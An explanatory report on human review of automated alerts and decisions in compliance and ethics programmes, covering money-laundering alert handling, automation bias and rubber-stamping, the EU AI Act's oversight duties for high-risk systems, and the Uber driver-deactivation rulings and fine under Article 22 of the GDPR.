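# Human review of AI decisions in compliance and ethics programmes: what it requires and where it fails

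## What compliance teams use AI for, and what a human reviewer is supposed to add

A compliance and ethics programme is the staff, rules and controls an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to breaches of the law or its own code of conduct. In a mid-sized manufacturer, it might be a handful of people who write the anti-bribery policy, train the sales force, run a hotline and investigate the reports it receives. A large bank may employ thousands, because the law requires it to monitor its customers as well as its staff. Much of the work is searching through many ordinary events for a few bad ones, and companies increasingly use software to do this.

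Compliance software compares records with a rule or a statistical pattern and, when something looks wrong, raises an alert for a person to examine. Payment monitoring flags transfers that don't fit what the bank knows about the customer. Screening tools compare the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists. Banks and brokers scan staff emails and chats for signs of insider dealing. Before a company takes on a distributor, a due-diligence tool searches ownership records and news reports for links to corruption. Hotline software sorts incoming reports by subject and urgency, which determines which one the investigator reads first. Other tools look for duplicate receipts in expense claims, or match employees' addresses against those of suppliers to find undeclared conflicts of interest. Some of these tools use machine learning, and others apply fixed rules written years ago.

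The European Banking Authority, the EU's bank regulator, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, but that figure covers everything from fraud detection to preparing meeting minutes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators, is a better guide to compliance uses. Among the financial firms, 57% had at least a pilot of AI for fraud detection, and 52% for money-laundering and customer identity checks. The money-laundering tools were mostly still pilots.

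The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* found that 25% of organisations across industries used AI or machine learning in their anti-fraud data analysis, up from 18% in 2024. The survey received 713 usable replies to more than 77,000 invitations, so this figure is only an indication. 43% of the organisations used data analytics, with or without AI, to monitor outgoing payments, and 39% used it to monitor purchasing. The Cambridge survey's use cases don't include hotline triage or conflict-of-interest checks.

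Companies usually have a person review an alert before they act on it, because an alert is weak evidence. The same pattern of deposits can come from a money launderer or from a restaurant that banks its takings once a week. The reviewer can find out things that are not in the data, judge whether the facts justify suspicion, and answer for the decision afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Alert review is mostly error detection, and it can catch only false alarms, because the reviewer doesn't see the misconduct that the software missed.

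### One payment, from alert to report

US bank examiners work from a Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual that sets out how a bank should handle suspicious activity under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US anti-money-laundering law. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the relevant part of the manual, covers five components: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and monitoring activity that continues afterwards.

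In a hypothetical case, a café owner deposits cash four times in nine days, each time a little under $10,000, and then wires $37,000 to a company abroad. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay under that threshold is itself an offence, known as structuring.

A junior analyst opens the alert. Job titles and powers vary from bank to bank, but this first reviewer typically sees the rule or score behind the alert, the recent transactions, any earlier alerts and the customer file, which includes the account owner's line of business and expected turnover. The analyst can clear the alert, which closes it as needing no further action, or escalate it, but cannot file a report or close the account.

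The second reviewer is an investigator with more time per case. They can look at the owner's other accounts, find out who owns or controls the foreign company, search registers and news, and ask branch staff what they know. The investigator may close the case or recommend a report.

A designated officer, working largely from the investigator's write-up, then decides whether the suspicion is worth reporting to FinCEN, the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury. Nobody at the bank has to decide whether the café owner laundered money. According to Open Exam Prep's *Escalation and Suspicious Activity Decisions*, a study guide for compliance staff, a US bank has 30 calendar days from first detecting the activity to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it has not yet identified a suspect, and nobody may tell the customer.

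A bank still has some work to do after filing a report, but less than many banks had assumed. They had come to read an official suggestion about reporting continued activity as a duty to review the customer again after each report. The Federal Reserve corrected this in guidance published in October 2025, which states that no separate review, manual or otherwise, is necessary.

### When the person looks

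A person can check a system's work at different moments, and the word "review" gets used for all of them.

Sanctions screening is the clearest example of review before an output takes effect. The software stops a payment because the payee's name resembles one on a list, and the payment stays blocked until a person releases it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense. The café case is less clear-cut because the analyst acts before any report goes out but probably after the $37,000 has left the country. Whether review comes "before" anything therefore depends on which consequence one means.

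Supervising the system while it runs is a different job, which doesn't involve approving individual alerts. For example, a manager watching alert volumes on a dashboard sees that one rule has started flagging every payroll run, and switches that rule off.

In a later audit, such as a quality check, a second person re-examines a sample of reviewers' decisions to measure how many were wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before harm occurs. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS objects to relying on samples because the harm may already have happened and errors in unsampled cases can stay hidden.

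There is a good argument against relying on real-time review alone, however. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from "systemic" oversight, which covers the system's behaviour over many cases, and from "compliance" oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. They think effective oversight often needs all three. An analyst who handles alerts one at a time could find each one reasonable and never learn that the software flags customers of one nationality at three times the rate of others.

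### How review goes wrong

Two kinds of error matter in any alert system. A false positive is an alert on innocent conduct, as when a screening tool holds up a payment to a dentist who shares a name with a sanctioned general. A missed case is real misconduct that the software did not flag or that a reviewer cleared. For example, a purchasing manager steers contracts to his brother-in-law's firm, and no tool connects the two men. Missed cases are harder to notice than false positives, which customers and analysts complain about.

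Reviewers also make errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would have shown that it was wrong. For example, an analyst clears an alert scored "low risk" although the customer file, open in the next window, lists a business that shut two years ago. Researchers have measured this effect in experiments in several professions. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. For example, an investigator sees one absurd alert and then ignores the model, even though it identifies reportable cases more reliably than she does.

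Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, as when a supervisor selects 200 closed alerts at the end of the day and signs them off with one click. It is easy to confuse with automation bias because in both cases the reviewer nearly always agrees with the machine. The difference is that an analyst with automation bias is trying to assess the output but is swayed by it. Better training might help that analyst, but it will do little for a supervisor who has ten minutes to review 200 alerts.

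You can't use agreement rates to tell the two apart, or to tell either from a reviewer who agrees because the system is right. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool was good or the officers were inattentive.

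### "Meaningful" and "effective" oversight

The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor it in substance rather than as a formality. It is effective when that involvement tangibly prevents or reduces harm, promotes fairness, or makes decisions more reliable and accountable. Both definitions mention better decisions, but the first mainly describes the reviewer's role and the second describes the results. A well-trained analyst with full authority and plenty of time could still miss the same subtle fraud that the software missed. An assessor can therefore judge the role from how the company has set up the work, but has to measure outcomes to know whether the oversight is effective.

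Most of the document is a list of twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken. It covers rule-based systems as well as AI and does not offer a legal interpretation. The EDPS takes its own examples mainly from medicine, transport and public services, and the compliance examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in a compliance team |
|---|---|
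| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A model built on card payments meets a new instant-payment service |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | An odd transaction gets a low score, and no alert reaches anyone |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A red "high risk" banner colours the analyst's reading of the file |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Analysts confirm every score, so the score is the decision |
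| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Clearing an alert needs a director's approval; escalating it needs none |
| People and machines work better together | Slow reviewers hold up fast screening and add inconsistent judgements |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The screen offers a "confirm" button and no other |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat list of reasons persuades the analyst to stop checking |
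| Oversight can make up for a weak system | A bank launches an inaccurate model because "analysts will catch it" |
| Reviewers know what to do | No guidance covers when to overrule a score |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | The alert that matters is the 180th of the day |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets reward closing alerts, so analysts close them |

Two of the EDPS's examples are similar to compliance work, and in both, human review failed even though the system was neither advanced nor confusing. Poland's employment offices used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the classification, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared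 scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

The catalogue is built from selected failures, so it does not show how often these assumptions are wrong. Its position on explanations is also less settled than its heading suggests. The EDPS warns that explanations can create false confidence, but later in the same document it recommends them, citing one study in which they reduced over-reliance and another in which they increased it. Many fraud teams do not have this problem yet, since only 6% of the ACFE's respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI models reach anti-fraud decisions.

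Evidence from bank supervision gives some support to the warning about weak systems. FinTech Global, in *EBA: 70% flag high AML risk in FinTech in 2025*, reported that more than half of the serious compliance failures in an EBA database came from badly implemented compliance technology. The EBA blamed poor oversight and a lack of in-house expertise.

### Two questions to put to any review

Human review is meaningful only when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them.

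One test of human review is whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome. Laws such as the EU AI Act require parts of what makes this possible, but much of it depends on staffing. US examiners check that a bank has enough people, with the right experience and tools, to review its alerts. Under the FFIEC manual, a bank should not set the volume of alerts solely to suit its existing staff. If reviewers cannot change the outcome, they have what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

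A compliance team may not notice if a reviewer stops reading alerts. If the analyst escalates the café owner's alert, an investigator reads the case and will soon spot careless work, but if the analyst clears it, the case normally ends there. A second person therefore reviews the escalated alerts, while the missed cases are among those that were cleared or never triggered an alert. An analyst who cleared everything unread would eventually stand out, but one who escalated a few plausible alerts each week and cleared the rest unread might not.

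A compliance team has to make a deliberate effort to notice wrongly cleared alerts. The obvious way is to run a quality check on cleared alerts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also points to airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A compliance team could plant test alerts in the same way.

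Reviewers also need records, but US guidance on keeping them is inconsistent. The October 2025 guidance told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. The consultancy Wipfli objected in *New SAR guidance* that regulators have repeatedly ordered penalised banks to improve these records, and that the examiners' manual still calls for a sample of such decisions. A bank that follows the October guidance saves its staff some paperwork but leaves whoever checks their work with much less information.

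## The EU AI Act: what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, legally requires some of what a reviewer needs. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes its strictest rules on another group, which it calls high-risk. Article 14 sets out what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, and Article 26(2) sets out what kind of person that must be. Neither article applies yet, and much of the software that compliance teams use will never fall under them.

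The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a monitoring tool is a provider, and the manufacturer that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a tool for its own use is both. Suppose the manufacturer's tool reads expense claims, the gifts register and work emails, and gives every salesperson a weekly misconduct score from 0 to 100. A compliance officer reviews the high scores and decides whether to open an investigation.

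### Five abilities the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and supply it in a way that lets the overseer do five things.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, if the provider trained a claim-scoring tool mostly on English-language claims, the compliance officer has to know that its scores for Portuguese claims from the Lisbon office are less reliable. The officer also needs to compare results across cases, since a fault in the system can be impossible to see in a single file.

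The person overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is especially important when the system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision, as most compliance tools do. A provider might put a warning in the manual or require the officer to record her own view before seeing the score, but Article 14 prescribes neither measure.

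The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of misconduct, or only that four in five colleagues scored lower, and an officer who confuses the two will open many pointless investigations. Sometimes even the provider can't fully explain the output. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a model case in which recruitment software relies on another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that builds the software is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements but depends on the model's developer for technical information. Without that information, the employer may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. The paper is a legal and technical analysis of an abstract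 system, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

The officer must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She can easily disregard a score that only she sees, but reversing the output is harder if the tool has already frozen the salesperson's company card. In that case, the provider has to build a way to undo the freeze.

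Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system or stop it, using a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is easier to define for a robot arm than for a compliance tool. Halting the misconduct score harms nobody, but a bank that switches off its payment monitoring lets payments through unchecked, and one that switches off sanctions screening may have to stop all payments.

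The provider must enable all five abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. For other high-risk systems, a company could probably comply by having someone supervise the system as it runs rather than review every case.

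Article 14 also has a narrower aim than a compliance team does. It requires oversight to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That covers a salesperson whom the tool wrongly flags for padding his expenses, but mostly not a colleague whose padding goes unnoticed, so the article concerns false positives much more than missed cases.

### The deployer's part

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The article doesn't define these terms. For the manufacturer, competence would presumably mean an officer who knows how expense fraud works, and training would cover this tool. She has authority if she can close a high-scoring case without asking the sales director. Support ought to include enough time, but Article 26(2) sets no maximum caseload.

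In Poland's employment offices, some managers discouraged or banned overrides, which shows why the deployer's duty is needed as well as the provider's. A provider can supply an override button but does not control what happens to the employee who presses it. Article 14 does, however, expressly allow the provider to identify measures that the deployer should put in place.

Only Article 14, the provider's article, mentions automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier object that this doesn't match what psychologists know about the bias's causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions. They therefore read Article 14 together with the deployer's article, so that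 deployers also have to make reviewers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but courts don't have to accept it.

### Which compliance tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment and access to essential services. Human review of a tool's results does not take the tool off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its provider's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company can't use that oversight to argue that its system isn't high-risk.

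The guidelines are still a draft, so companies that classify their tools now are relying on a text that could change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and has until August 2027 to publish the final version. No final version seems to have appeared by mid-September 2026.

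An AI system that monitors employees and gives them a misconduct score would be high-risk. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates the performance and behaviour of people at work, and the European Commission considers either monitoring or evaluating enough. Behaviour includes whether people follow workplace rules or are likely to, and the Commission's draft guidelines give employee risk profiling as an example. The category also covers freelancers and contractors.

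The draft excludes from the high-risk category tools that an employer uses only to meet an external legal duty, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules, provided the employer doesn't also use them to judge staff for employment purposes. It also excludes tools used only to protect property and company assets. If the law requires a bank to scan traders' chats for insider dealing, the tool it uses is probably outside the high-risk category, unless a desk head consults the alerts before deciding bonuses.

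Surveillance that uncovers insider dealing may well lead to a disciplinary hearing, and the draft's wording doesn't settle whether that gives it an employment purpose. Tools that enforce a company's own code of conduct have even less protection. If only its own rules ban staff from accepting concert tickets from suppliers, a company can't easily claim that it monitors the gifts register to meet an external legal duty.

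An AI system that scores a person's ability and willingness to pay is high-risk if the score helps to decide access to a loan, a mortgage, housing or another essential service. It stays high-risk even when a loan officer makes the final decision. A tool that scores only companies falls outside this category, as long as its provider doesn't intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances.

Annex III's entry on credit scoring exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that spots forged income statements or altered identity documents. Fraud detection must be the tool's main purpose, so the tool must mainly look for patterns and anomalies and not estimate whether the applicant will repay. It remains exempt even if the lender later uses its output in the credit assessment. The exemption applies only to the credit entry, so a fraud detector aimed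 at a company's own staff would instead have to qualify as a tool that purely protects company assets.

Software that detects money laundering, one of the main uses of AI in bank compliance, is also outside the Act's oversight rules. It falls under the credit assessment category in Annex III only if its provider also intends it for that purpose. Otherwise it doesn't need the exemption for financial fraud, which wouldn't apply anyway because the Commission doesn't treat money laundering as financial fraud. Nor does the software count as law enforcement, another area in Annex III, when a private firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations. If the café owner had banked in Lyon, the software behind the alert would most likely have been outside Article 14.

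A provider whose tool falls under Annex III may still exempt it if the tool only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The human reviewer's role can count as evidence that the tool does no more than this. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that scores people or recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment, and a tool that profiles people can never be exempt. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules doesn't make it exempt either, because the Commission assesses linked components, including AI agents that work together, as a single system.

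These rules can apply to software that a company uses to check its own reviewers. A tool that compares analysts' closed cases and flags inconsistent decisions could qualify as pattern detection. If it also rates the analysts for their annual appraisal, it no longer qualifies and becomes a high-risk system that needs an overseer.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticised this exemption before the draft appeared. A person may rely too heavily on a tool that officially only supports the decision, and Article 14 offers no protection once the provider has declared the tool exempt. The draft partly addresses this by excluding case-by-case recommendations from the exemption and by requiring that any human review following pattern detection be meaningful and comprehensive. But the provider still assesses whether its own tool is exempt, and no authority has to approve that assessment before the tool goes on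 sale.

### When the duties begin

In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26(2), now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The new date doesn't depend on the standards being ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

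According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the EU market before that date comes under the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A misconduct-scoring tool that goes on sale to private companies in November 2027 and is never substantially modified could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26(2) indefinitely. A compliance team that buys such a tool will want to know when it first went on the market and what the provider has changed since.

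One duty concerning staff already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that the people who operate and use AI for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new wording requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and the difficulty of finding one strict rule to suit every kind of organisation.

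This makes little difference to the compliance officer with the misconduct score, since Article 26(2) will separately require that she have the necessary competence and training. It matters more for an analyst who clears money-laundering alerts, because the softened Article 4 may be the only part of the Act that deals with their skills.

### Awareness of bias, or oversight that works

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't expressly require anyone to show that the overseer resists it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Some measures reduce the bias without raising awareness of it. One is a lighter workload, which the wording of Article 14 doesn't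 clearly cover.

A breach would also be hard to prove. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the officer may have had her own reasons for agreeing with a wrong score. Psychologists usually study the bias through experiments, but recreating a company's review process as an experiment after something has gone wrong would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told reviewers about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. This evidence would expose a supervisor who signed off 200 alerts with one click, but it would be less useful against an analyst who spent ten minutes on each file and still deferred to the score.

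The expert also has to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for minority groups will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool selects four out of ten men and three out of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and breaches the provider's measure. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on statistics. It is difficult to prove that a reviewer wrongly accepted an output when people disagree about whether the output was wrong. Compliance teams often face the same difficulty, since a bank that reports the café owner may never learn whether any money was laundered.

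The same two authors nevertheless defend a stricter reading. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and they argue that this is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the awareness measures worked. On their reading, evidence that reviewers over-relied on the system could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine.

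The text only partly supports this reading. Article 14 concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system, and it requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively. A provider whose own trials showed compliance officers accepting obviously wrong scores would struggle to meet that requirement, so results matter at the design stage. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) expressly requires the deployer to count reviewers' mistakes once the system is running. The manufacturer could appoint a trained officer, give her full authority and a reasonable caseload, never re-examine a case she had cleared, and still reasonably argue that it had complied. Complying with both articles also would not settle whether a decision was solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

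Tougher action against automation bias could cause other errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act mentions this bias but not algorithm aversion, which gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to reject outputs too often. They suggest that legislators may have preferred human error to letting machines decide. In compliance work, some of the harm would fall on other people, because an officer who distrusts every low score will investigate more innocent salespeople.

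Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The standards would cover all the relevant biases and bind deployers as well as providers. The most rigorous version would require a test of each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Such tests are feasible, and the Commission has run its own experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand a test for every high-risk system. As an alternative, they propose a checklist verified by psychologists.

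A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard for AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own guide to Article 14.

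DIN describes the draft standard as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the emphasis is again on providers. Such a standard can specify how a screen should present a misconduct score, but it is less likely to specify how many scores one compliance officer has to review in a day.

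## Uber's fraud reviews: when a human reviewer does not count in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still covers much of the compliance software that falls outside the AI Act's oversight rules. It has applied since 2018, to fixed rules as well as machine learning. Uber faced a dispute under Article 22 after it shut drivers out of its ride-hailing app for suspected fraud. The company pointed to its human reviewers, and the courts had to decide whether those reviewers counted under the law.

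### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's contract has a legal effect. Cutting off a freelancer's main source of work affects them significantly even if the contract remains in force. Targeted advertising usually does neither. Although the article is worded as a right, European regulators treat it as a general prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

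Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision.

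A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If employees rubber-stamp the output, the decision still counts as fully automated. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote the guidelines' example of a review that does count, in which a person assesses the case and considers other factors in making the final decision. It is unclear whether an analyst who spends twenty minutes looking only at the score would meet this standard.

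The AI Act's Article 14 is mainly about whether an overseer *can* intervene. Under Article 22, it matters whether somebody actually did.

### How Uber decided that a driver had cheated

The four drivers in the main case had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, describes two kinds of accusation: that drivers posed as their own passengers to collect cancellation fees, and that they manipulated the app to see which rides paid best before accepting one.

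According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's summary of the later appeal, Uber told the court that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. For instance, a driver who cancelled several rides within a short time might trigger a signal for cancellation fraud. Staff on Uber's operational risk team then investigated the signal, using their own knowledge and experience and written protocols that required them to analyse facts and circumstances besides the software's information. Uber deactivated an account only if two members of the team agreed.

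On paper, this is a stronger review than many compliance alerts get. Either employee could block the deactivation, and both had instructions to look beyond the alert.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021 and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the reason was largely procedural. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its review. The court therefore did not have to find out whether the staff followed the protocols. An Uber spokesperson nevertheless told Computer Weekly that the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement" in Uber's processes.

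The drivers won in part. Uber had not told two of them what it accused them of doing, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that the court ordered Uber to give those two access to the personal data behind its decision.

A few weeks earlier, in a separate case, the same court had declared that Uber's decisions on another group of drivers were solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber had to reinstate the drivers. The court gave that judgment by default, without hearing Uber's side. Neither ruling followed a dispute over what the reviewers had done.

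### Why one driver's case came out differently

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions on three of the four drivers were solely automated and breached Article 22. It accepted that a person had intervened in the decision on the fourth driver.

Several facts counted against Uber. It had written in its privacy statement that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users who had engaged in fraud. The messages to the three drivers referred to fraud without mentioning any specific conduct. Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

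WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for Uber's other cases, in which the risk team contacted drivers after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation. Uber said its team investigated every case manually, but in the court's view it had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), a study of European rulings on automated decisions, reports that the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. That seems a weak point, because an analyst in Kraków with the ride records and a telephone can investigate a London driver about as well as one in London.

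The fourth driver had received a message describing the conduct that led to the deactivation. Uber also said it had interviewed the driver beforehand, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court did not rule out that someone had opened the other three files, and analysts may have reviewed them carefully. But a protocol can't prove that they did, because it only sets out what staff should do. An interview with the driver shows that an employee did something in that particular case, and it can also bring out facts that the software doesn't have. For example, a driver who cancelled nine rides in an afternoon might explain that his phone kept losing its signal, and an analyst could check that.

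An interview is limited evidence of a good review, because the analyst might have made up her mind before she rang the driver. BDK Advokati's summary doesn't suggest that the court examined how the interview affected the decision, so the fourth driver's review may have been less meaningful than the outcome implies.

The ruling also doesn't make interviews compulsory. The GDPR guarantees people the chance to give their side as a safeguard when an automated decision falls under an exception. Here, the court used the lack of contact as evidence of whether a person or software had made the decision. BDK Advokati concludes from the case that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before any decision based on automated processing. That is good practice in most fraud cases, but Article 22 doesn't require it when a person has genuinely made the decision.

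Other records could presumably have helped Uber. An analyst might have noted what she checked outside the software and why it persuaded her. Uber could have identified the suspicious rides in a letter to the driver. Figures on how many flagged drivers the team had cleared would have shown whether reviewers ever rejected the software's flags.

Such records matter even more to a bank's compliance team, which often can't interview the customer without revealing a suspicious activity report. When a European bank closes a customer's account after an alert, its case file may be the only proof that a person made the decision.

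A company rarely loses because it failed to show what its staff had done. In Dutch law, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, so the drivers would normally have had to prove their claim that the decisions were automated. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the Court of Appeal partly reversed the burden of proof. The court may have had little choice in practice, because a dismissed driver can't know what the risk team did.

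### What the drivers could then find out

The finding also determined what Uber had to explain. The Court of Appeal held that the right to information about a system's logic covers only decisions that are solely automated. The three drivers were therefore entitled to learn which factors Uber had considered and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, but the driver whom Uber had interviewed lost on this point. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court did not accept that as a reason to withhold everything.

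Metikoš criticises this result because software can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. The driver has just as much reason to want an explanation in that case. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch ruling, a company that can show a human intervened avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain the software's logic. This gives companies a reason to keep careful records, but also to do only as much human review as they need to qualify.

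In October 2023, after the appeal, the district court held that Uber had failed to give two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, and the total was growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. The union says Uber had supplied only more information about its human review and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The court rejected this attempt to reopen the appeal ruling. Describing the reviewers' work could no longer help Uber, because the drivers were now entitled to know how the software worked.

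### The 2026 fine: no reviewer at all

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers and moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

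CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the finding that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the published decision doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, and that the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

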